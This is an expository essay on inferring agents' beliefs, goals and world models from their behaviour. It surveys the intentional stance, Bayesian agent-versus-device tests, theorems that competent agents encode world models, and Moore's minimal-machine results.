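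Dennett's approach keeps beliefs and goals but treats them as tools for predicting behaviour. In *True Believers*, he contrasts realists, who think having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that an observer can only guess at, with interpretationists, who think it is more like having style or talent.

Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever they make sensible. The alternative is the physical stance, which means predicting from the system's construction and the laws of physics. As Orseau and colleagues explain, the intentional stance is little help with a falling stone, because Newton's laws explain why the stone follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. The intentional stance is more useful for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. One of its neural networks plays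 well by reacting to the board without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and lets us predict a lot.

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice of stance into a calculation. A device description is just an input-output rule, while an agent description assumes that the system takes a best action for some goal in some environment, with occasional errors. Let $M_d$ be the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the device descriptions, and $M_g$ the same average over the agent descriptions. With equal prior probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

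$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{actions and observations}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the device descriptions, each move depends on the triangle's last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With 24 possible situations and four possible moves in each, there are about 280 trillion rules, even before allowing for errors. The agent descriptions had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The table gives the code length of the triangle's moves under each kind of description, converted to bits. Each bit of difference doubles the odds in favour of the kind of description that gives the shorter code.

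| What the triangle did | Bits as a device | Bits as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 29 | 66 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would have done | 121 | 104 |
| Set off for one balloon, then turned towards another | 93 | 44 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 204 | 208 |

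The straight path to the magenta balloon favours "agent" by more than 900 to 1. The slow route to the blue balloon favours "agent" even more strongly, because that balloon was hard to reach and simple reactions would rarely have got there. For the random path, the method gives "device" a probability of 0.92, but this means little because both kinds of description needed slightly more than 200 bits, which is enough to record 100 random moves in four directions at 2 bits each.

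Every agent description in these tests contained the true map of the grid. The method also allows for agents that are unsure of their surroundings, but the experiments used it only to infer what the triangle wanted.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how much a goal helps to predict behaviour. Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or right and goes towards it four times out of five. If we know only that the mouse has two options, each choice takes 1 bit to record. If we assume that it seeks the cheese but sometimes errs, each choice takes 0.72 bits on average. The difference, 0.28 bits, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and so would one that always ran away, since the goal predicts its choices just as well in reverse. MacDermott and colleagues say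 that the second mouse could be given a negative score instead. More data would push the probability from Orseau's method towards 0 or 1, but the imperfect mouse's score would stay at about 0.28 bits per choice.

### As-if agents

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, start from the whole policy instead of a single run, and look for every combination of belief and goal that would make the policy rational. They put the belief and the goal into one object, a teleo-environment. This is an imagined environment that responds to each action with an observation and also with a signal, hidden from the agent, for success or no success. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for a teleo-environment $\varepsilon$ if no other policy $\pi'$ has a better chance of succeeding at least once:

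$$P(\text{at least one success} \mid \pi, \varepsilon) \;\geq\; P(\text{at least one success} \mid \pi', \varepsilon) \quad \text{for every } \pi'$$

If this holds, $\varepsilon$ is a permissible attribution, meaning we can consistently treat the system as if it believed it was in $\varepsilon$ and wanted to succeed there. The imagined environment needn't resemble the system's real surroundings.

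High and Low, which both always press left, show how little this determines about an agent's beliefs. Suppose each left press in a game succeeds with probability 1/2, until a right press makes success permanently impossible. An agent that always presses left is certain to succeed eventually, while one that first presses right at step three has only a 3/4 chance. Always pressing left is the only optimal policy. This remains true if the game also shows a symbol that has no effect on success, whether the symbol is a 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1. Both beliefs about the source are therefore permissible for both agents, and we can't tell from the policy which agent holds which belief.

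The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), proves that every deterministic policy is the only best policy for some teleo-environment. As in the button game, one can choose a teleo-environment where any departure from the policy makes success impossible. A policy that involves chance can't be the only best one, because it is a mixture of deterministic policies that would each do equally well. It can still be one of many best policies, for instance in a game where actions make no difference. Every system can therefore be read as an agent, at least trivially. McGregor and colleagues present this as a challenge to Orseau's approach, since being optimal for *something* doesn't distinguish agents from anything else. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem in their tests only by restricting them to four goals and a fixed map.

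As-if beliefs change with experience, but they may not match the actual probabilities. Suppose an agent's first step leads either to success and room X, with probability 0.9, or to failure and room Y. The rooms look identical. In X, action A would bring a second success, and in Y, action B would bring a first. A second success adds nothing, so the agent should choose B, which succeeds in Y and loses nothing in X. Someone who saw only this choice might conclude that the agent was sure it was in Y.

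McGregor and colleagues call the updating rule behind this "value-laden filtering". The rule updates the attributed belief by Bayes' rule, conditioning on both the new observation and the assumption that the agent hasn't succeeded yet. They also show that there is always another attribution that updates in the ordinary way, which can be found by imagining that success can happen only once. Under that attribution, the agent still thinks it is probably in X but knows it has nothing left to gain there. The same choice of B fits both an agent that is certain it is in Y and one that gives Y a probability of 0.1.

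Suppose a driver has to take the second exit but can't remember whether she has passed the first. If she always turns off, she leaves too early, and if she never does, she misses her exit. Her best policy without memory is to turn off with probability one half at each exit, which succeeds one time in four. McGregor and colleagues show that in a problem of this kind, no attribution that updates by value-laden filtering fits the best memoryless policy.

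### Too many readings

Philosophers first met this problem in the study of language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the thesis that what a speaker says will always have rival interpretations, with no objective criterion to decide between them. For a realist, this counts against relying on behaviour, because if a policy fits both 0.9 and 0.1, at most one of these is what the agent really expects, and the policy doesn't reveal it.

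The behavioural reply is that a belief is a useful summary of behaviour, and there can be more than one useful summary. McGregor and colleagues regard the variety of readings as a strength of their account, since Dennett's stance was always something an observer chooses to take. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is real because it is a good abstract object, even though it isn't a physical part of anything. He contrasts it with an equally well-defined but useless point, his "lost sock center", which is the centre of the smallest sphere that can be drawn around all the socks he has ever lost.

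By this standard, many permissible attributions are as useless as lost sock centres. "It believes that it must do exactly what it does or lose all hope" fits any deterministic system and explains nothing. McGregor and colleagues agree that such a belief would rarely, if ever, help to explain a real agent. They admit that their framework does not yet offer a way to identify the better attributions, and suspect that a solution will have to account for agents' limited resources.

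Dennett's comparison is weak in one respect, because an object has only one centre of gravity, whereas a policy can have many equally good readings. Preferring simple readings would rule out contrived ones, but it wouldn't help choose between High and Low, because 0.9 and 0.1 are about equally simple. McGregor and colleagues say the readings can be "of very different character". The readings aren't just the same belief on different scales, as they might be in classical decision theory.

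A behaviourist can accept this, provided that the readings all predict the same actions. But then "what the agent expects" no longer refers to any one thing. On this view, behaviour determines everything there is to know about an agent, but only because that doesn't include a unique predictor.

### The observer's choices

For the path on which the triangle changed direction, Orseau and colleagues got the figure of 44 bits by letting an agent change its goal partway. When they made it keep one goal throughout, the agent descriptions needed 133 bits, far more than the 93 for a device. Whether the path counts overwhelmingly as an agent's or as a device's therefore also depends on whether the agent is allowed to change its goal.

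The prior weights also matter. If they depend only on the length of a description, one can redescribe any agent as a device with a limited increase in length, by adding a program that works out what the agent would do. If they also penalise computing time, but not the time agents spend planning, then almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for each bit in the description of a goal. They acknowledge that the result is a subjective probability that depends on the observer.

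Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measure of agency can avoid such choices. They start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a "reference frame", a set of prior commitments about what counts.

Niels Bohr illustrated the boundary between an agent and the world with a person holding a stick, which we can treat as part of either. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in a causal model of it. Goals are the hardest case. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°". A reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since every policy is then optimal. A fixed rule that gives different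 outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and in a simple maze it would run the same way in each case. They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness can't be objective, because it shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

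That conclusion seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but once we have chosen the frame, an object has a definite speed. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* makes a similar claim about Dennett's intentional stance: how well it predicts a system is an objective fact for a given observer. Abel and colleagues suggest that we could choose frames by how useful they are for prediction, though they haven't worked this out formally and describe their whole argument as philosophical.

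The policy-predictor account also requires some of these choices, because a policy or predictor can't be defined until a boundary is drawn. Changing the frame doesn't distinguish High from Low, since the two agents get the same verdict in every frame as long as we keep the boundary fixed and judge only by the policy.

### Programs inside the world they describe

Everything so far has assumed that the agent is separate from its environment, but a real program runs on a computer that is part of the world. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory of how an agent could reason about a universe that contains it, therefore defines intelligence for a program's source code and not for its policy alone.

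The source code enters the definition by determining the policy, as a behaviourist would expect, but it can also enter through the goal. "Make Alice happy" means the same thing whichever program has that goal, while "make me happy" has to refer to the program itself. A goal about a program's own observations also has to mention that program's code, so two programs with identical policies could get different scores.

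Vanessa Kosoy, who helped to develop the theory, has remarked that the resulting measure is far from purely behavioural. It depends on the agent's source code, though this might seem to matter only for locating the agent in the universe. Kosoy gives two further reasons. First, the agent can use a computer to help it think, and its policy covers its exchanges with that computer as well as with the outside world, so in a sense the policy includes some of the agent's thoughts. Second, the agent exists only if its code is running and the calculations it supposedly makes physically take place.

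A behaviourist could accept the first of these reasons by moving the boundary inwards and counting messages to the computer as actions. The second is harder to accommodate, because someone could write a complete policy in a book and leave it in a drawer. The book would specify an action after every history, but no agent would be carrying out the policy.

### Behaviour compared with the policy-predictor pair

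The definitions differ in what they attribute to an agent and in which systems they can tell apart.

| Definition | Expectations it attributes to the agent | Separates High from Low? | Separates agents from other systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and predictor | One predictor | Yes | No |
| Legg-Hutter score | None | No | No, but it ranks them |
| Bayesian test of agent against device | Those in the likeliest agent descriptions | No | Yes, with a probability |
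| As-if agent | Any that make the policy optimal for some goal | No | No |
| Physicalist intelligence | Those the evaluator assumes | Possibly, if their source code differs | No, but it ranks programs |

The policy-predictor pair allows the finest distinctions between agents that act alike, but even a stone could qualify as an agent with only one possible action, and we could attach any predictor to it. The pair also contains no goal. It can include the expectation of the driver on the long road that there will be traffic on the short one, but we would still need to know that she wants to get home quickly before we could call her choice sensible.

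All the definitions distinguish the two thermostats that differ only in their response to an "error" reading, if we know their whole policies. The Bayesian test usually uses a single run, so it would miss the difference if the error never occurred in that run. The Legg-Hutter score covers environments in which errors do occur, so the two thermostats will normally have different scores. Under the as-if account, there is some imagined environment in which one thermostat is optimal and the other isn't.

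Only the policy-predictor pair determines how surprised an agent should be. With the nine-in-ten source, Low's predictor gives an average surprise about 2.5 bits per symbol higher than High's. Under every definition that uses the policy alone, this difference is zero unless one of the agents acts on its surprise.

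## Competent behaviour as evidence of a world model

High and Low can share a policy because pressing left doesn't require knowledge of the source. Richens and colleagues argue that this happens only when tasks are easy. If an agent succeeds at enough different goals, its choices must vary with the facts about its environment, so an outsider who knows the goals can infer those facts from the choices.

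### The good regulator theorem

The idea that competence requires a model is much older. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that keeps another system steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature.

Conant and Ashby's proof establishes less than their paper's title suggests. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that, under several strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises a system's entropy must respond to each state with one definite action. Conant and Ashby treat this mapping from states to actions as the regulator's model.

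But the rule can pair every state with the same action. Suppose a pond stays at the same level in any weather as long as its outlet is open. A regulator that always keeps the outlet open controls the level perfectly, so it counts as a model of the pond, although its one action contains no information about rain. In *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi (2026) makes the same point about simple tasks in general and adds that a thermostat can control a room's temperature from moment to moment just by reacting to the current reading.

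Later work in control theory showed that an agent with an accurate model and a belief state can act optimally. As Nayebi points out, this means a model is sufficient for success, but not that it is necessary. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it isn't necessary, because "the world is its own best model" and an agent can keep looking at it. Whether success requires a world model is part of the agent structure problem, the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, leave aside how the system is built and ask how much information about the world one can extract from a successful policy.

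### What the newer theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues assume an environment with finitely many states, where the agent always sees the current state. The chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and these chances never change. The agent has at least two actions and can eventually reach any state from any other, so no mistake is permanent. Its policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal. The thermostat's room meets these conditions if the sensor is accurate.

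The agent's goals can combine conditions in sequence or as alternatives, and a goal's depth is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. For example, Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a series of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair takes ten steps, the goal has depth 10. A competent robot will attempt the repair only if its chance of success is high enough compared with that of finding an engineer, so we can infer something about those chances from its choice.

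The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a failure rate $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth $n$,

$$P(\text{success} \mid \pi) \;\geq\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\text{success} \mid \pi')$$

If the best possible policy achieves a goal with probability 0.6, an agent with a failure rate of 0.2 must achieve it with probability at least 0.48.

Let $p$ be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some next state. Theorem 1 states that the policy determines an estimate $\hat p$ of this probability, with an error of at most

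$$|\hat p - p| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The same holds for every transition, so the policy determines a model of the whole environment. Planning finds a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a model. Theorem 1 covers the remaining case, finding the model from the policy and the goals.

### How a choice reveals a probability

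In the thermostat's room, turning the heater on when the room is cold leads to a warm reading with probability 0.8. Suppose an outsider doesn't know this number but can give the agent any goal, and chooses goals of the following kind:

The agent must *either* turn the heater on now and then get a warm reading on at most $k$ of the next ten occasions when it turns the heater on in a cold room, *or* turn the heater off now and then get a warm reading on more than $k$ of those ten.

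The agent's first action only shows which alternative it has chosen. Whichever it chose, it then has to complete ten trials, and since there is no time limit, it can always wait for the room to get cold again. It can't influence how a trial turns out, so its best chance of success is the probability that ten independent trials give the right number of warm readings.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ warm readings | Chance of more than $k$ | Best first action |
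|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | off |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | off |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | on |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | on |

The outsider raises $k$ from 0 until the agent first starts with "on". A perfect agent does so at $k = 8$, the median number of warm readings in ten trials. Dividing by ten gives an estimate of 0.8. This matches the true probability exactly, but partly by luck, because a perfect agent would switch at 8 for any true probability between about 0.74 and 0.84. More trials would narrow this range.

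A less competent agent can switch in the wrong place, but it can't be far off. With a failure rate of 0.2, it must still switch at 8, because at 7 and at 8 the worse alternative has less than 80% of the better one's chance. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may wait until 9, because at 8 the worse alternative's chance, 0.38, is more than half of the better one's, 0.62. If it does wait, the outsider would estimate 0.9.

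Each trial adds two conditions to the goal (turn the heater on in a cold room, then get the right reading), and the opening action adds one, so ten trials make a goal of depth 21. At that depth, the theorem's bound on the error is about 0.13 for a perfect agent. To guarantee an error below 0.01, the outsider needs 1,600 trials, or a depth of 3,201. If the agent has a failure rate of 0.9, meaning it may succeed only a tenth as often as the best policy, the outsider needs ten times as many trials. Richens and colleagues emphasise that any failure rate below 1 is enough if the goals are deep enough, but few real agents will ever show that they can handle goals with thousands of conditions.

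The bound is also weak for rare events. If the heater had a 1% chance of warming the room, the bound for ten trials would allow an error of about three percentage points, and the outsider might conclude that the heater never worked. An agent with limited depth or some failures may therefore know nothing about rare transitions.

### Agents with only immediate goals

The argument requires goals that take more than one step. In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is perfect at every goal it must achieve with its next step, its policy for those goals places no limit on any transition probability.

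Their proof uses an environment where every action has the same effect, so every policy is perfect, whatever the probabilities are. An outsider who sees only the agent's choices can't rule out such an environment. In the thermostat's room, an agent whose goal is warmth at the next reading turns the heater on. This is the right choice if "on" leads to warmth with probability 0.8 and "off" with probability 0.4, but also if the probabilities are 0.11 and 0.10.

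The choice does show that "on" is at least as good as "off". Harwood and colleagues measure how much information such rankings contain. They start with an outsider who considers all possible environments equally likely, then tell the outsider which deterministic policy earns the most reward. They prove that if the environment has $n$ states and the agent has $m$ actions, the outsider gains exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits about the environment. This holds for any reward that depends on the state and isn't the same in every state. It even holds for an agent that counts only the next step's reward, provided it might start in any state.

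An agent rewarded for warmth in a room with two states and two actions has four possible policies. Each is best in a quarter of all possible rooms, so knowing the best policy gives 2 bits of information about the room. Learning that "on" is best in both states rules out three quarters of the rooms, but the probability of warmth after "on" could still be anywhere between 0 and 1. This is consistent with Theorem 2, which concerns single probabilities rather than comparisons between them.

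This result needs only one goal, but the model it guarantees is very incomplete. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, the best policy provides about 46 bits of information, while a full model contains 1,900 independent probabilities. Harwood and colleagues assume that the policy is exactly optimal and has no memory, and they leave imperfect policies for later work.

### Recovering a model in practice

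Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, with ten agents for each amount of experience. A program then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. It used simpler goals than those in the proof, having each agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. The table gives the average error of these estimates for three amounts of experience.

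| Steps of experience | Error at depth 10 | Error at depth 50 | Error at depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so its failure rate as the theorem defines it was 1, and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The estimates were still fairly accurate for agents with enough experience, because the agents did well on average.

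But deeper goals soon stopped reducing the error. These agents chose their actions by consulting a model they had learned, so deeper goals revealed that model more exactly, including its mistakes. The remaining error is about what limited experience would produce. An agent with 10,000 steps of experience tries each combination of state and action about 100 times, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03.

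The experiment is therefore good evidence that an outsider can infer an agent's model from its choices when the agent has an explicit model and uses it. It isn't evidence that agents without an explicit model also contain a model, because all the agents in the experiment had an explicit one. Richens and colleagues rely on the theorem for that claim.

### Average performance and random choices

Competence at every goal is a demanding requirement, and many trained agents choose their actions partly at random. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) allows random choices and requires only that the agent's regret be low on average over the either-or goals, so the agent may do badly on some goals. Regret is the fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best achievable.

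The proof treats each either-or goal as a bet. Suppose the two alternatives succeed with probabilities $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the agent picks the worse one with probability $w$. Each wrong pick costs the difference between them, so the regret is

$$\delta = w\,\frac{|u_1 - u_2|}{\max(u_1, u_2)}$$

Low regret rules out frequent bad choices only when one alternative is clearly better than the other. In the heater example at $k = 7$, the alternatives have chances of 0.68 and 0.32, and the fraction is about 0.52, so an agent with a regret of 0.05 on this goal can pick the worse alternative at most about one time in ten. If the chances were 0.51 and 0.49, an agent could pick the worse one every time and have a regret of only 0.04.

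Since the agent no longer switches at a single value of $k$, Nayebi adds up the probability that it picks "more than $k$" for every $k$ from 0 to the number of trials. Subtracting one half from this total and dividing the result by the number of trials gives the estimate. In the ten-trial example, a perfect agent picks "more than $k$" for the eight values from 0 to 7, so the estimate is (8 − 0.5)/10 = 0.75. For an agent that picks the better alternative 90% of the time, the estimate is 0.70 and the average regret is about 0.09.

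With $N$ trials and an average regret of $\bar\delta$, Nayebi proves that the error, averaged over all transitions, is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{\frac{1+2\gamma}{1-2\gamma}} \;+\; \bar\delta\,\frac{1+2\gamma}{4\gamma} \;+\; O\!\left(\frac1N\right)$$

Here $\gamma$ is any number between 0 and 1/2. It sets how far above one half the better alternative's chance must be before the proof relies on the agent's choice. With $\gamma = 1/4$, 10,000 trials and an average regret of 0.02, the first two terms are about 0.017 and 0.03.

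More trials shrink the first term but not the second. A larger $\gamma$ can lower the second term towards $\bar\delta$, but never below it. By contrast, the bound in Richens and colleagues' theorem shrinks to zero as the goals get deeper. This difference makes sense because an agent with low average regret may be completely wrong about a few transitions, however deep the goals are.

Even a perfect estimate of every transition probability can leave open what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. We can adapt an example from Nayebi to show this. In one room, a hidden coin toss decides whether the next reading is warm, and the heater does nothing. In another, heads means warm if the heater is off and cold if it is on, and tails means the reverse. Each heater setting gives warmth half the time in both rooms, so their transition probabilities are the same. But if the heater was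 off and the room got warm, turning it on would have made no difference in the first room and would have kept the second cold. However skilled an agent is at these goals, it doesn't need to know which room it is in.

### Simpler goals, hidden states and partial models

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also allows random choices but still requires competence at every goal. The failure rate must then be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two alternatives always achieves at least half the best chance of success, and we can learn nothing from its choices. A deterministic agent can't randomise in this way, so Richens and colleagues could allow any failure rate below 1.

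Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. A ten-trial goal covers 1,024 possible sequences of results joined by "or", but a goal needs only two, such as "*either* start with 'on' and get $r$ warm readings in a row, *or* start with 'off' and get $s$ cold ones in a row". With the heater, the probability is 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21 for seven warm readings in a row, 0.2 for a single cold reading, and about 0.17 for eight warm readings in a row. A perfect agent therefore prefers seven warm readings to one cold one, but one cold reading to eight warm ones. These two choices place the heater's probability between about 0.797 and 0.812, a much narrower range than the ten-trial goals give. For deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half, Cifuentes proves that the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log N)/N$, where $N$ sets the length of the runs.

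More surprisingly, an agent's behaviour can still be revealing when the state is hidden from it. Suppose the thermostat's sensor sticks and always shows "cold", but the goals still refer to the room's real temperature. The agent can choose its first action and then switch the heater on and off at random. It will eventually have turned the heater on in a cold room ten times, although it will never know when. Its best chance of success is the same as if the sensor worked, so a perfect agent's first action still reveals the 0.8.

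Cifuentes finds this counterintuitive and explains it by the way the goals refer to real states. If they referred to the sensor's readings instead, a stuck sensor would make every policy equally good and the agent's choices would reveal nothing about the room. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if the agent had to finish quickly, since acting at random wastes time. (Nayebi treats hidden states differently, by asking what an agent must remember.)

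The remaining extension concerns agents that are competent with only some of their actions. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) calls an action an "affordance" in a given state if it reliably has its intended result there. Picking up a block is an affordance for a robot hand next to the block but not for one across the room. The paper proves that if a deterministic agent plans well with its affordances, its policy encodes a partial world model, which covers those actions and may leave out everything else.

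Their agent may also miss its target on a small share of tasks. Suppose it comes within 0.1 of the best chance of success on at least 99% of tasks up to depth 100. Then the recovered model has less than a one in 2,000 chance of being wrong about an afforded action by more than about 0.105. This depends on their assumption that failures on different tasks are independent. In practice, an agent that misunderstands one block will probably fail at many of the tasks that involve it, so the true chance could be much higher.

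### Information or representation?

These theorems show that a competent agent's policy contains information about the true environment, but a critic can accept all of them and still deny that the agent represents its environment.

Suppose an engineer who knows how the heater works writes down the right action for every goal on a long list and installs the list in a controller. The controller looks up each goal and takes the listed action. It passes every test, and the outsider's method recovers 0.8 from its choices. But the controller has never predicted anything, and the 0.8 looks more like the engineer's expectation than the controller's.

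If we give the agent an idle predictor like Low's, a disconnected display that always forecasts warmth with probability 0.1, the outsider still recovers 0.8. The agent is perfectly competent even though its predictor is badly wrong.

The outsider also relies on the fact that the agent is competent, which isn't in the policy. If someone applied the same method to a machine that always starts with "on", they would estimate the chance of warmth as 0, but that estimate would not be evidence about the room or about anything in the machine.

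Richens and colleagues accept much of this. They say they have proved that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. They say they aimed to recover the environment's true dynamics, not the "subjective world model" behind the agent's actions.

They answer the rest by saying that an agent has a world model if a general procedure can recover one from its policy. Researchers who look for world models inside neural networks often train a second program, a probe, to translate the network's internal activity into facts such as the position of pieces on a board. It can then be unclear whether the model was in the network or the probe. The procedure of Richens and colleagues avoids this problem because it is the same for every agent and environment that meets their conditions. It contains nothing about heaters,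 so the 0.8 must have come from the policy.

By this standard, the controller with the list has a world model. That conclusion is defensible, since a printed tide table is a model of the tides even though the paper it is printed on makes no predictions. Legg and Hutter similarly accepted that a gigantic table of answers could count as intelligent.

Richens and colleagues also address the agent's own expectations by replacing the assumption that the agent does well in the real world with the assumption that it does well *by its own model*, allowing for some errors in planning. The same proof then recovers the agent's model, whether or not it is true. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a delivery drone whose map labels a highway as the delivery address. The drone isn't competent in the real world, but if it plans well on its map, this version of the theorem would recover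 the map, including the mistake.

Either-or goals also reveal more than a single bet does. Two agents that expected a 1 with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 placed the same bet on the next symbol, but given either-or goals about ten symbols, the first would switch at $k = 6$ and the second at $k = 9$. The outsider needs to see only the agent's preferred action for each goal, not the complete ranking that Savage's theorem requires.

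However, this version assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which is what the critic doubts about the controller. It therefore excludes the disconnected display by assumption, without showing that one can't exist.

The critic is right that a competent agent can have a false predictor. But some other part of the agent must then produce the right choices, and that part contains accurate information about the environment. In the controller, that part is the list. Ramsey's standard supports taking the list's 0.8, rather than the display's 0.1, as what the controller expects, because the controller acts on the list.

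A list still differs from a model that an agent can plan with, because the list covers only the goals on it. An agent that stores 0.8 and can calculate with it can work out what to do for a goal it has never met. The proofs need only a modest set of goals, which a fairly short list could cover, but nobody could write a list for every goal. Even the thermostat's room, with two states and two actions, has 48 basic goals and 2,304 sequences of two. Because a goal can join any selection of these sequences with "or", there are about $2^{2304}$ goals of depth two, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A physical agent that was competent at all of them would have to calculate at least some of its answers from something much smaller than a list.

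## What a complete policy fixes about the machine inside

A controller that looks up its answers in a list can have the same policy as one that calculates them, so even a complete policy doesn't show which kind of machine produced it. But if we know the whole policy, including the responses to histories that never occur in practice, we can work out the smallest machine that would respond this way. Under one condition on how the machine updates its state, there is only one smallest machine.

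### Moore's sealed machines

The result goes back to *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, which the mathematician Edward Moore published in 1956. Moore imagined a machine with a finite number of internal states. Its current state determines its output, and its current state and the next input together determine its next state. An experimenter can choose the inputs and read the outputs but can't look inside.

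Suppose a policy receives observations that are each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 otherwise. A dial with four positions, numbered 0 to 3, can carry out this policy. Each 1 moves the dial on by one position, with 3 leading back to 0, and the machine outputs 1 whenever the dial is at 1 or 3. A dial with six positions would also work, as would a two-position switch that flips whenever a 1 arrives. If all three machines start at zero, nobody can tell them apart from their inputs and outputs alone.

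We can shrink the larger machines step by step.

1. Discard any state that the machine can never reach, and group the rest by their outputs.
2. If some input sends two members of a group to different groups, split the group to separate them.
3. Repeat step 2 until nothing splits, then turn each group into a single state.

For the four-position dial, step 1 gives the groups {0, 2} and {1, 3}. An input of 0 leaves the dial where it is, and an input of 1 moves both positions in each group to the other group. Neither group splits, so the result is the two-position switch.

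If the policy requires different outputs after two histories, either immediately or after the same further inputs, the machine must be in different states after those histories, because the same inputs from the same state always produce the same outputs. The machine therefore needs at least one state for each class of histories it has to distinguish. If it has exactly one per class, the policy determines the output of each state and where each input leads. We can choose only the names of the states, such as "odd" and "even" or "up" and "down".

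This argument starts from the whole policy, but Moore proved that no finite experiment can reveal it. A machine might act like the switch for its first million inputs and then output only 0s. Moore also proved that a finite experiment can identify the smallest equivalent machine if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states and the machine can get from any state to any other. The limit helps because if two states of a machine with $n$ states ever respond differently, some sequence of at most $n-1$ inputs will show the difference.

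Experiments also change the machine's state. Moore described a four-state machine in which any two states respond differently to some input. But a first input of 1 sends states A and B to the same state, and a first input of 0 sends A and C to the same state. If the machine started in A, the experimenter can't prove it from a single run. To learn the whole policy of such a machine, the experimenter needs a way to reset it or identical copies of it.

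### Causal states

Moore's machines never act at random, but many agents do. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extended the idea of a smallest machine to systems whose outputs depend partly on chance. The physicists Elliott, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Quantum adaptive agents with efficient long-term memories*, use their construction to find the least memory that an agent needs. Two histories $h$ and $h'$ belong to the same causal state if

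$$P(\text{future actions} \mid h, x) = P(\text{future actions} \mid h', x) \quad \text{for every sequence } x \text{ of future observations}$$

The parity policy has two causal states. One contains every history with an odd number of 1s, and the other contains the rest. The policy's ε-transducer (epsilon-transducer) is the machine with one state for each causal state. Its current state determines the probability of each action, and the state, action and observation then determine the next state.

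An example from Elliott and colleagues shows why the words "every sequence" matter. A machine has two states, A and B. If it receives a 0, it outputs 0 and goes to A from either state. If it receives a 1, it outputs 0 and goes to B if it was in A, but outputs 1 and goes to A if it was in B. So it outputs 1 for every second 1 in an unbroken run. In an environment that never sends two 1s in a row, it outputs only 0s, and a machine with one state could replace it without anyone noticing, because the second state is needed only for histories that never occur there.

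According to Elliott and colleagues, the ε-transducer stores less information than any other classical (non-quantum) agent with the same policy. This holds for agents whose memory depends only on their history. A machine whose memory also depends on private coin tosses can sometimes implement the same policy with fewer states.

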